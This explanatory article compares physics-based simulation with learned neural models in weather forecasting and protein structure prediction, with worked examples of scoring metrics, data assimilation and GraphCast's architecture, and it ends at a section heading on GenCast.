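# Physics-based simulation and learned models in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction

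## Simulation code, learned models and how their accuracy is scored

Scientists predict the behaviour of a physical system, such as the atmosphere or a protein molecule, in two main ways. They can write down a theory of the system and have a computer work out its consequences, which is called simulation, or they can fit a neural network to records of how such systems behaved in the past. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numbers are adjusted by a training procedure until its outputs match the records. For decades simulation gave the best weather forecasts, and many researchers hoped it would also show how proteins fold into their three-dimensional shapes. Neural networks have since overtaken simulation on most standard measures in weather forecasting, and by a wide margin in protein structure prediction.

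Researchers in both fields keep careful records of who predicted what and how large the errors were. The two fields are therefore useful test cases for the AI safety question of how much accuracy people lose if they insist on a predictive model they can read.

### A cup of coffee, predicted twice

A hot drink cools quickly at first and then more slowly. Newton's law of cooling puts this into an equation, in which the rate of cooling is proportional to the difference between the drink and its surroundings:

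$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -r\,(T - T_s)$$

Here T is the temperature of the coffee, T_s is the temperature of the room, and r is a "cooling constant". A programming exercise from the University of Cambridge solves the equation in small steps. The program treats the rate of cooling as fixed for a short interval, updates the temperature, then recalculates the rate and repeats. Downey (2017), in *Modeling and Simulation in Python*, starts the coffee at 90 °C in a room at 22 °C, with r at 0.01 per minute and steps of one minute. The first step lowers the temperature by 0.01 × 68 = 0.68 degrees, to 89.32 °C. The second lowers it by 0.67 degrees, to 88.65 °C. After thirty steps the coffee is at 72.3 °C. The exact solution from calculus is 72.4 °C, so the stepping introduces an error of less than a tenth of a degree.

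A program of this kind is theory-derived code, meaning that its variables and update rules come from a stated physical theory. Physics-based weather models and simulations of folding proteins are much larger, but they also step a set of physical quantities forward in time.

No single value of r fits the readings from either of two real cups. *Measuring Temperature & Newton's Law of Cooling*, a class exercise from North Dakota State University, lists readings from a cup that started at 186 °F in a room at 71 °F. The first minute implies an r of about 0.063, and the readings from minute 8 to minute 48 imply about 0.024. A program that uses the later value from the start puts the coffee at 166 °F after eight minutes, when the measured temperature was 156 °F. If the program uses the early value, it puts the coffee almost at room temperature by minute 48, when the coffee was still at 104 °F. A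 2017 lecture class at the City University of New York measured a cup of hot water and got the same pattern, with r falling by about half over an hour and a half.

The second approach trains a network on records of many cooling cups, without using a law. Each training example would pair a cup's temperature now with its temperature five minutes later. The network's numbers start as random values, and training turns it into a learned model by passing the prediction errors backwards through its layers and adjusting the numbers to reduce them. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe the same idea for the atmosphere in *Pangu-Weather*, where they assume that a network can learn the function from today's weather to tomorrow's "without knowing the actual physical procedure". A learned model of coffee would reproduce the fast early cooling, because the records contain it. But if every recorded cup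 stood in a warm room, the model might be badly wrong about a cup in a freezer, whereas Downey's program only needs a new value for the room temperature.

Theory-derived code also relies on data. Someone has to measure r, and the big weather codes contain fitted formulas. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *WeatherBench 2*, a benchmark for comparing weather models, that even a grid with points about 9 km apart is too coarse to resolve clouds, so modellers approximate their effect. Theory-derived code differs from learned models in that people chose the form of the equations and know what each fitted number is for.

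A network can also learn from a simulation. If we run the coffee program ten thousand times with different starting values and train a network on the output, we get a learned emulator, a fast copy of the program that has the same faults, including the single r. Most learned weather models are emulators at least in part. Their training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF made it by combining decades of observations with short forecasts from the 2016 version of its physics code, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Rasp and colleagues call ERA5 "a model simulation" that is closer to the truth for some variables than for others, and note that for the first six hours of many forecasts, a network only has to learn to emulate that version of the IFS. But the observations keep pulling ERA5 back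 towards the real atmosphere, and without them it would be hard to see how a network trained on it could beat the IFS. AlphaFold, the network that transformed protein structure prediction, is not an emulator in this sense, since its basic training data were some 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment.

### What makes code inspectable

A model is inspectable, or readable, if a person can say what each part of it stands for and trace a prediction back through those parts. The coffee program easily meets this definition. Its variables are named for real quantities, such as the room temperature, which anyone can check with a thermometer. Its update rule is a published law that others have tested separately, and a sceptic can redo any step on paper.

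This helps most when the program is wrong. The forecast for minute 8 was ten degrees too warm, and the error has few possible causes. Either r changes as the coffee cools, or the equation leaves out something that carries heat away in the first minutes. Evaporation and the cold cup are the obvious candidates, and a student could test both in an afternoon.

Networks are harder to read than simulation code. Each of the four networks in Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model from Huawei, contains about 64 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Anyone who has the files can inspect them all, but none is labelled with a name such as "room temperature". Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, says that AlphaFold's 93 million parameters are not a "theory" or "explanation" in the conventional sense. Readability is a matter of degree, however. A weather code can be clear in every line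 but too long for any one person to have read, and researchers can sometimes work out what parts of a network do.

An AI system that plans ahead needs a world model, the part that predicts what will happen in its environment, including the effects of its own actions. If the world model were code like the coffee example, people overseeing the system could read what it expects and check the reasoning before letting it act. But such code might predict less accurately than a neural network, perhaps so much less that nobody would use it.

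### Scoring a weather forecast

The most common score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. Take the difference between forecast and outcome in each case, square it, average the squares and take the square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2}$$

Four forecasts that miss by 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees have an average miss of 2 degrees but an RMSE of 2.65, because squaring makes the large miss count for more. For global forecasts, Rasp and colleagues also weight each grid cell by its area, since cells near the poles are small and would otherwise count for too much.

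Because root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each error, it favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, even when that average will never occur. Suppose tomorrow will be either 10 or 20 degrees, with equal chances. A forecaster who always says 15 in such cases is off by 5 every time, for an RMSE of 5. One who always says 10 is right half the time and off by 10 the other half, for an RMSE of 7.1. Networks trained to minimise squared error tend towards such averages, and *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting weather maps as blurry, especially at longer lead times (the gap between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for).

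Weather centres therefore also run ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and grade the whole set. The standard grade is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It compares two curves. The forecast curve F(y) gives the share of ensemble members at or below each temperature y. The outcome curve is 0 below the observed temperature x and 1 from there upwards. CRPS squares the gap between the curves and adds it up:

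$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(y) - \mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\}\right]^2 dy$$

For example, an ensemble forecasts 20, 22 and 24 degrees, and the observed temperature is 23. Between 20 and 22, the forecast curve is at 1/3 and the outcome curve is at 0, so the squared gap is 1/9, which contributes 0.22 over the 2 degrees. Between 22 and 23, the gap is 2/3, which adds 0.44. Between 23 and 24, the outcome curve is at 1 and the gap is 1/3 again, which adds 0.11. The total is 7/9, or about 0.78 degrees, and a lower score is better.

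In practice researchers use an equivalent formula for an ensemble of N members, which *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives alongside the integral:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|x_i - x| - \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|$$

The first term is the average size of the forecast errors, here (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.67. The second term measures the spread of the forecasts, here 16/18 = 0.89, and subtracting it from the first again gives 0.78. With only one forecast, the second term is zero and CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 22 scores 1.0. The ensemble has the same centre but scores better because it included the possibility of a warmer day.

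CRPS figures from different papers are not always comparable, because some researchers use a "fair" version, which divides the spread term by 2N(N − 1) to estimate the score of an ensemble with unlimited members. For the three-member example it gives 0.33. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the ordinary version is biased for small ensembles and favours overconfident ones. Price and colleagues nevertheless use the ordinary version for GenCast, a learned ensemble model from Google DeepMind, because their forecasts reuse a fixed set of starting states, which the fair version would not model correctly. With their 50 members, the choice changes the spread term by only about 2 per cent.

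Raw scores mean little to anyone who does not work with them daily, so papers often convert them into a percentage skill score against a reference forecast:

$$\text{Skill} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{score of the model}}{\text{score of the reference}}\right)$$

The ensemble above, with 0.78 against 1.0, has a skill of 22 per cent relative to the single forecast. A negative value would mean it did worse. Skill depends heavily on the choice of reference. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the Pangu-Weather paper, reports five-day errors for a standard measure of the large-scale pressure pattern, about 5.5 km up. Pangu-Weather's RMSE was 296.7, the IFS's was 333.7 and that of an earlier network, FourCastNet, was 462.5. Pangu-Weather's skill is therefore 11 per cent relative to the IFS and 36 per cent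 relative to FourCastNet.

Scores also depend on which data stand in for the truth. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the record* that the ranking of models can reverse when only those data change, for example from ERA5 to the starting states of ECMWF's operational forecasts.

### Scoring a protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biochemists call each link in the chain a residue. To grade a predicted shape, assessors lay it over the experimental one and measure how far each residue has strayed, using one carbon atom per residue as the marker. The distances are in ångströms (Å), ten-billionths of a metre; a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The main score in CASP, the blind test of structure prediction that has run every two years since 1994, is GDT_TS. CASP's *Results Table HELP* defines it as the average of four percentages:

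$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

GDT_TS is the average of P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈, the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. If those percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 77.5. The score is only roughly the percentage of residues in the right place, although people often describe it that way. In this example, none of the four cut-offs captures exactly 77.5 per cent of residues.

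The software searches for the best way to lay one structure over the other. It starts from a short stretch of the chain, finds the best fit between the two structures there, and collects every residue that now falls within the cut-off. It then refits on that larger set and repeats until the set stops changing. It tries many starting stretches and keeps the largest set.

An RMSE over all residues would be simpler, but one loose end of the chain can inflate it. If 90 residues of a 100-residue protein sit within half an ångström of the truth and a floppy tail of 10 lies 20 Å away, the RMSE is 6.3 Å, which makes the model look poor. Its GDT_TS is 90. The drawback of GDT_TS is that a residue 9 Å out of place lowers the score as much as one 50 Å out.

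### What "accuracy given up" can mean

If people keep using physics code because they can read it, even though a learned model is more accurate, they give up some accuracy. That loss can be measured in several units, which do not always give the same impression of its size.

One is the error at equal lead time. At five days, in the comparison above, staying with the IFS meant an RMSE about 12 per cent higher than Pangu-Weather's. (The network's error was 11 per cent lower; the two figures differ because they start from different bases.)

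Another way to express the gap between two models is lead time at equal error, or how much earlier the better model gives a forecast of the same quality. Bi and colleagues call this the "forecast time gain" and put it at 10 to 15 hours over the IFS for most variables, and at more than 24 hours for some, such as humidity. Part of that gain may be an artefact of the test, because they started Pangu-Weather from ERA5, which at some hours of the day draws on observations made up to nine hours after the nominal start of the forecast, while live forecasts get about three. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's own learned system, the AIFS, improves precipitation forecasts by about 10 per cent in the medium range, which they equate to between half a day and a day of lead time. The conversion depends on how fast errors grow. A 10 per cent gap equals roughly half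 a day of lead time where errors grow by a fifth per day, and a full day where they grow by a tenth. Lead time is probably the easiest unit to weigh against readability, since an emergency planner knows how useful an extra half-day is. Protein structure prediction has no equivalent, so the gap there has to be given in points of GDT_TS or in the number of proteins that one method predicts better than the other.

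Papers on learned weather models also often report the share of test targets on which the model beats a competitor, where a target is one variable at one height and one lead time. Price and colleagues report that GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets. This share doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so a model that was reliably 1 per cent better on every target would score 100 per cent. It also depends on the metric, and falls to 82 per cent when the same paper compares the RMSE of the two ensemble averages. Many of the targets are also closely related, since a model that predicts temperature accurately at one height five days ahead will usually do so at the next height up.

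## How a physics-based weather model computes a forecast

At the start of the twentieth century, the American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather from the laws of physics. A forecaster would measure the current state of the atmosphere and solve equations for how it changes, much as the coffee program works forward from 90 °C. Meteorologists call this method numerical weather prediction. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, call the idea audacious. At the time there were few routine observations and no computers, and nobody knew whether the weather was predictable. A group in Princeton ran the first computer simulations in 1950, for days that had already passed, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954.

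The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issued its first operational forecast on 1 August 1979. Its current system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), combines new observations with its own previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate how that state changes, one time step at a time, and repeats the run with slight variations to produce an ensemble of forecasts.

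### Observations and the analysis

Satellites, weather balloons, aircraft, buoys and ground stations supplied roughly ten million usable observations a day when Bauer and colleagues wrote their review. That is far too few to determine the model's state, which consists of about a billion numbers. The gaps are worst for winds in the tropics. Many instruments also measure the model's variables only indirectly. A satellite, for example, records radiation coming up from the atmosphere, and forecasters have to infer temperature and humidity from it.

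Weather centres fill the gaps with a short forecast from the previous cycle, called the background. It covers the whole globe and is usually close to right. Data assimilation is the procedure that corrects the background towards the observations, and the corrected state is the analysis. ECMWF uses a method called 4D-Var (four-dimensional variational assimilation), which searches for the starting state with the lowest value of a cost function. Hólm (2009), in *Variational Data Assimilation*, writes the function as:

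$$J(x_0) = \frac{1}{2}(x_0 - x_b)^T B^{-1}(x_0 - x_b) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\left[H_i(x_i) - y_i\right]^T R_i^{-1}\left[H_i(x_i) - y_i\right]$$

The first part penalises a starting state for differing from the background, and the second penalises it for missing the observations. The symbols mean the following:

- x₀ is the candidate starting state, and x_b is the background.
- B describes how large the errors in the background usually are, and how an error in one place goes together with errors elsewhere.
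- x_i is the state that the forecast model reaches at time i if it starts from x₀.
- y_i is the set of observations made at time i.
- H_i converts a model state into what the instruments would have measured, for example the radiation that a satellite would have recorded.
- R_i describes how large the errors in those observations usually are.

For a single temperature, each part is a squared difference divided by a squared typical error. Suppose the background is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of half a degree. The analysis is the value of x that minimizes ½(x − 10)²/1 + ½(x − 12)²/0.25, which is 11.6 °C. It is much closer to the thermometer reading than to the background because the thermometer is more accurate.

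In the real system, B also spreads each correction to places without instruments, because if the background is too cold over one town, it is probably too cold over the next. A full table of such links between a billion numbers would have a billion billion entries, so ECMWF approximates it. The approximation is based partly on an ensemble of 50 parallel assimilations, in which the centre adds random noise to the observations and measures how much the results differ.

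The fourth dimension is time. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes 12-hour windows, with observations sorted into 15-minute slots. The noon analysis uses observations from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC. Because the model connects the start of the window to the end, a wind measured at 20:00 can correct the state at 09:00. The corrected state has to develop in a way that is consistent with the physics.

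There are too many possible states to try them all, so the code works in loops. It first runs the full model through the window and records the difference between the model and each observation. It then uses a simplified, linear version of the model on a coarser grid to find a correction that lowers the cost. A companion program called the adjoint traces the differences back in time to the starting state, much as training a neural network passes errors backwards through its layers. The code adds the correction and repeats the loop, running it four times in all. The operational cost function also has terms for errors in the model itself and for spurious fast waves.

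### The equations of motion

The model describes the air by its wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, plus the water it carries as cloud, rain, ice and snow. The main equations in ECMWF's documentation look like this once we drop the factors for longitude and latitude and a small correction for humidity:

$$\text{Momentum:}\quad \frac{D\mathbf{v}}{Dt} = -f\,\mathbf{k}\times\mathbf{v} - \nabla\phi - R_d T_v\nabla\ln p + \mathbf{P}_v + \mathbf{K}_v$$

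$$\text{Energy:}\quad \frac{DT}{Dt} = \frac{\kappa T_v\,\omega}{p} + P_T + K_T$$

$$\text{Moisture:}\quad \frac{Dq}{Dt} = P_q + K_q$$

$$\text{Mass:}\quad \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial \eta}\right) + \nabla\cdot\left(\mathbf{v}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \eta}\right) + \frac{\partial}{\partial \eta}\left(\dot\eta\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \eta}\right) = 0$$

D/Dt is the rate of change for a moving parcel of air. The momentum equation is Newton's second law for the horizontal wind **v**. The Earth's rotation deflects the wind (the term with f, where **k** points straight up), and differences in pressure push it. Two terms describe that push because the model's layers slope over mountains. One contains φ, which is height multiplied by gravity, and the other contains the pressure p. R_d is the gas constant for dry air, and T_v is the temperature T adjusted for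 moisture.

In the energy equation, ω is the rate at which the pressure on a parcel changes, and κ is a constant of about 0.29. Rising air moves to lower pressure, expands and cools. The moisture equation has no ω term because a parcel keeps its water vapour, q, unless some process adds or removes it. The mass equation conserves air as it flows into and out of each part of a layer. The vertical coordinate, η, runs from 0 at the top of the atmosphere to 1 at the ground, and η with a dot is the speed at which air crosses the layers. Another equation gives φ from the weight of the air. The K terms smooth out small-scale noise, and the P terms represent everything the grid is too coarse to show.

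A computer cannot handle a smooth atmosphere, so modellers cut it into layers and columns and replace each derivative with differences between neighbours. Take the effect of vertical motion on the temperature of layer k, with layers numbered from the top down:

$$\left(\dot\eta\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial \eta}\right)_k = \frac{1}{2\Delta p_k}\left[W_{k+1/2}\,(T_{k+1} - T_k) + W_{k-1/2}\,(T_k - T_{k-1})\right]$$

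Δp_k is the thickness of the layer in units of pressure. The two W's are the flows of air through its lower and upper faces, and they are negative when air rises. Say the layer is 20 hectopascals (hPa) thick and air rises through both faces at 2 hPa per hour. The layer is at 272.0 K, the one above at 271.0 K and the one below at 273.4 K. The line of code then computes:

$$\frac{1}{40}\left[(-2)(1.4) + (-2)(1.0)\right] = -0.12 \text{ K per hour}$$

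This term is on the same side of the equation as the rate of change of temperature, so moving it to the other side flips its sign. Warmer air arriving from below heats the layer by 0.12 degrees an hour, or 0.018 degrees in a nine-minute step. The air also expands as it rises, which cools it by about 0.18 degrees an hour at a pressure of 850 hPa, so overall the layer cools slightly.

ECMWF has since replaced this formula with more accurate methods. For each grid point, the current code calculates where the air arriving there was at the start of the time step, estimates the old values at that location from the surrounding points, and assigns them to the grid point. This allows much longer time steps, which made finer grids practical in the early 1990s.

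### Processes too small for the grid

The P terms come from parametrisations, approximate formulas for processes that happen between grid points. A thundercloud may be only a few kilometres wide, but it moves a great deal of heat and water. ECMWF's *Convective cloud processes and precipitation* explains that the convection scheme predicts only the effect of clouds on the surrounding air, not the individual clouds.

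The convection scheme looks at one column of air at a time. It calculates the convective available potential energy (CAPE), which is the energy a parcel of air would gain by rising through the column. For deep clouds, it then sets the strength of the updraughts so that they use up this energy over a given time. Other schemes handle sunlight and heat radiation, turbulence, cloud droplets and ice, drag from hills too small for the grid to represent, and the exchange of heat and water with soil, snow and plants. The IFS runs the schemes in a fixed order, and each one generally starts from the values updated by the previous one. The full radiation calculation takes a lot of computing time, so it runs only once an hour and on a coarser grid.

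These formulas produce much of what the public thinks of as weather, including rain, cloud cover and the temperature two metres above the ground. They are also the least certain part of the code, and many contain constants that modellers have tuned.

### The ensemble

A single forecast does not show how reliable it is, so ECMWF has run ensembles of forecasts since November 1992. It now makes one unperturbed forecast and 50 perturbed ones twice a day, each extending 15 days ahead.

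The perturbed forecasts start from different states. Some of the differences come from the 50 parallel assimilations, which show where the analysis is uncertain. ECMWF found in experiments that these assimilations do not capture every source of error, so it adds disturbances called singular vectors, patterns that it calculates will grow fastest over the next 48 hours. The forecasts also differ in their physics. Since November 2024, a scheme has randomly varied 27 uncertain elements of the parametrisations, such as those for convection and turbulence, in patterns that change over days and weeks.

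### The IFS in 2026

The IFS grid has points about 9 km apart and 137 levels, the highest at a pressure of 0.01 hPa. DKRZ, Germany's climate computing centre, counts 6,599,680 columns in this grid, so there are about 904 million points across all levels. A ten-day forecast takes 1,600 steps of nine minutes each. ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction* gives the computing time as about 30 minutes on around 50 nodes, the separate machines that make up a supercomputer. All 51 members of ECMWF's ensemble have run at this resolution since 2023, when ECMWF halved the ensemble's grid spacing from 18 km.

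The latest version of the IFS, Cycle 50r1, went live on 12 May 2026. It uses observations of the ocean surface and the air to correct the model's state of both at once, and merges the old single forecast, HRES, with the unperturbed member of the ensemble. ECMWF also had to adapt its learned system, the AIFS, to the new cycle. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes a specific change to how the model handles convection. In earlier versions, showers tended to rain out where they formed, often along a coast, whereas real showers would have drifted inland. The new code passes much of this rain to the cloud scheme, where the wind can carry it and some of it can evaporate.

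In the team's tests, forecasts of tropical temperature and wind at some heights improved by up to 7 per cent, and the error in rainfall fell by 1 to 2 per cent. But forecasts of temperature near the ground in the tropics got 1 to 2 per cent worse, and those of the pressure pattern in the stratosphere got up to 15 per cent worse. The ensemble's CRPS for rain and surface wind also worsened by up to 3 per cent. The wind score worsened largely because the team had deliberately narrowed a spread that produced spurious extremes. Allowing for uncertainty in the observations removed almost all of the loss for wind and half of the loss for rain. Even an upgrade that is better overall rarely improves every score, because changing one part of the code can disrupt another part that had been compensating for its errors.

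### Why forecasts fail

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two almost identical states develop into different weather. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz concluded that there is a limit to how far ahead such systems can be predicted, and that it varies with their state. Even a perfect model would eventually fail unless it started from a perfect analysis. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for high-impact weather and about a month for large-scale patterns.

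Chaos also makes forecasts hard to extend. If small errors doubled every two days, halving the error in the starting state would extend the useful forecast by two days. Halving it again would add only two more, even though the second improvement might be much harder to achieve. In practice, each halving adds less time than the one before, because errors at small scales grow more quickly and spread to larger ones.

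Errors in the starting state can cause forecast errors far away. The six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 misplaced a large wave in the winds over Europe. Bauer and colleagues trace the wave back to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind observations and the forecasts had large errors within 24 hours. A second run, held close to the analysis in this region only, had about half the error over Europe.

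Parametrisations add new errors at every step, and a finer grid does not necessarily remove them. At a spacing of around 15 km, the grid can represent part of a large tropical storm system, but convection schemes are designed as if it represents none of it. Small plumes of rising air may need a parametrisation even at 1 km. Still, ECMWF's documentation cites studies in which differences between two centres' forecasts usually came more from the analysis than from the model.

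### A day per decade

Meteorologists usually measure long-term progress by how well forecasts predict the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up. They correlate the forecast departures from normal with the actual ones, and treat a correlation above 60 per cent as useful. Bauer and colleagues found that, by this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) gives a similar rate over a longer period, with one-week forecasts in 2020 about as good as three-day forecasts in 1980.

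Better models, better assimilation and more observations have all improved forecasts, and their effects are hard to separate because each makes the others more useful. The effect of variational assimilation is easiest to see in the southern hemisphere, which has few ground stations. Forecasts there used to be clearly worse than those for the north, but the gap largely closed after 1999, once the method allowed centres to make good use of satellite data.

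Computing power at weather centres grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, and each extra day of useful forecast came with roughly a hundredfold increase. 4D-Var took more than ten years to develop before ECMWF adopted it in 1997, and the UK Met Office followed only in 2004. By 2015 the models had millions of lines of code and ran on computers among the 20 most powerful in the world.

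ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, was still improving when learned models overtook it. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, in 2025 the IFS made its largest gain in skill for over a decade, thanks to upgrades at the end of 2024. The ensemble's errors in temperature and wind near the ground fell by 10 per cent, although its skill in forecasting rain rose by only 0.5 to 1 per cent.

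### How ERA5 is made

ECMWF's archived analyses from its daily forecasts are a poor record of past weather. Those from 1985 came from a much cruder model than those from 2025, so some apparent changes in the weather are caused by changes in the code. A reanalysis avoids this by using one version of the system to assimilate all the old observations. ERA5 uses the 2016 version of the IFS and provides hourly estimates of the atmosphere from 1940 to the present, on a grid of about a quarter of a degree, according to Pinnington (2026) in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*. Because a reanalysis isn't produced to a forecast deadline, it can use every observation in the 12-hour window, so starting from ERA5 may have given Pangu-Weather an advantage.

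ERA5's reliability varies by year and by variable, even though one version of the code produced the whole record. There were no satellites in 1940, so ERA5 relies more on the model for that year than for 2020. Balloon and satellite observations directly correct the temperature of the upper air, but ERA5's rainfall comes mostly from the parametrisations, and so does what a network learns from it.

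ECMWF has prepared a successor, ERA6, which was about to enter production in February 2026. It uses Cycle 49r2 of the IFS, the version that Cycle 50r1 builds on.

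## How GraphCast, GenCast and later learned models forecast weather

ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. Researchers can pair each state with the one six hours later and train a neural network on those pairs. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a good model to examine in detail because the company released its code and trained weights, and because later models from Google and ECMWF share its basic design.

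### GraphCast, one step at a time

GraphCast takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state from six hours earlier, and outputs the state six hours ahead. For a ten-day forecast, the program runs the network 40 times, feeding each output back in as input. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report in *GraphCast* that two input states worked better than one in early experiments, and that a third helped too little to justify the extra memory.

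Each state covers 1,038,240 points on a quarter-degree grid, spaced about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has five surface variables, such as rainfall and the temperature two metres above the ground, and six variables at each of 37 pressure levels (temperature, humidity, three components of wind, and a measure of height). That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million for the globe. The network also receives values it doesn't have to forecast, including the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, the time of day and year, the height of the ground, and whether the point is land or sea.

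A latitude-longitude grid is awkward to compute on because its points crowd together near the poles. GraphCast therefore does most of its computation on a mesh of triangles. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Each of six refinement steps splits every triangle into four and pushes the new corners out onto the sphere, which gives a final mesh of 40,962 nodes about 120 km apart. GraphCast also keeps the links from all the coarser meshes, and the longest links span about 7,000 km.

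The network has three parts. In the encoder, each mesh node gathers the data from nearby grid points and condenses them into a list of 512 numbers. These numbers have no names or units; training determines what they represent. The second part, the processor, passes information between the mesh nodes in 16 rounds. For a link from a sending node s to a receiving node r, one round computes:

$$m_{s\to r} = \text{MLP}_1(e_{s\to r},\, v_s,\, v_r), \qquad v_r \leftarrow v_r + \text{MLP}_2\Big(v_r,\, \sum_s m_{s\to r}\Big)$$

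Here v_s and v_r are the lists of numbers at the two nodes, e is a similar list for the link, and each MLP is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The first MLP turns the state of both nodes into a "message". The second adds up the messages arriving at a node and computes how the node should change. In 16 rounds, information could travel about 1,900 km through the short links alone, but the long links allow it to reach the other side of the globe.

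In the decoder, each grid point receives messages from the three corners of the mesh triangle it lies in. A final small network converts these messages into 227 changes, which GraphCast adds to the current state to get the next one. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, few for a model of this kind, because it applies the same small networks at every node and link.

### What the training rewards

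Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. Training lowers a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T\,|G|}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j} s_j\, w_j\, a_i\left(\hat{x}^{\,\tau}_{i,j} - x^{\,\tau}_{i,j}\right)^2$$

The bracket is the difference between the forecast and ERA5 for variable j at grid point i, τ steps ahead. The outer sums average it over T forecast steps and all points in the grid G, and the program also averages over 32 starting dates at a time. The factor a_i is the area of the grid cell. The factor s_j makes variables with different units comparable by dividing by how much each one normally varies from one step to the next.

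The remaining factor, w_j, reflects a choice about which errors matter most. Lam and colleagues weighted each level by its pressure, as a proxy for air density, so an error near the ground counts about 20 times as much as one at 50 hPa. Levels at 50 hPa and above get 0.66 per cent of the total weight, and the physics model tends to beat GraphCast there. For the surface variables, the team tuned the weights until the network did about equally well on all of them, ending with 1 for temperature and 0.1 for each of the others.

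For the first 300,000 training updates, the network predicted only one step ahead. But in a real forecast it has to work from its own slightly wrong output, so in a final phase of 11,000 updates the team lengthened the training forecasts from two steps to twelve, or three days, and passed the errors back through all the steps.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Squared error favours forecasting an average, as in the earlier example of a day that will be either 10 or 20 degrees. A short derivation shows why. Let X be the value that eventually occurs at some place, μ the average of its possible values, and f the forecast. The expected squared error is:

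$$E[(X-f)^2] = E[(X-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu - f)\,E[X-\mu] + (\mu-f)^2 = \text{Var}(X) + (\mu - f)^2$$

The middle term is zero because the mean of X is μ. The variance of X does not depend on the forecast, so the error can be reduced only by bringing f closer to μ. A network that minimises squared error therefore tends to forecast the mean of the futures possible from its starting state.

For example, a storm that lowers the air pressure at its centre by 40 hPa might be equally likely to follow either of two tracks. The table shows the pressure drop at five points from north to south.

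| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern track | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Southern track | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A forecaster who picks the northern track has no error half the time. The other half, the forecast is off by 40 at two points, and the squared errors add up to 3,200, so the average score is 1,600. A forecast with no storm is off by 40 at one point whichever way the storm goes, so it also scores 1,600. The average forecast, with two storms of half the strength, is always off by 20 at two points and scores 800. It has the best score, even though everyone can rule out two weak storms.

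Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a storm forecast in the wrong place counts as both a false alarm and a miss. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) say it is why the first generation of learned models increasingly smoothed their forecasts as lead time grew. With many possible tracks instead of two, the storm spreads into one broad, shallow dip.

The effect is visible in forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in October 2019. Price and colleagues compared GraphCast's humidity map with the average of 50 GenCast forecasts. Both maps were blurry one day ahead and blurrier at 15 days, while each GenCast forecast remained sharp. Averaging also distorts quantities calculated from the forecast. If a wind of 30 metres per second is equally likely to come from the east or the west, the average wind is zero, and the map shows a calm. GraphCast does underestimate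 wind speeds by a large margin.

Blurring lowers GraphCast's RMSE but explains little of its lead over the physics model. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90 per cent of 1,380 targets. When Lam and colleagues blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that minimised its RMSE, GraphCast still had the lower RMSE on 88 per cent.

Smoothing is a bigger problem for ensembles. If every member is close to the average, the members differ far too little to reflect the real uncertainty in the forecast. Price and colleagues found this when they ran GraphCast from many slightly different starting states.

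### GenCast: from noise to one possible future

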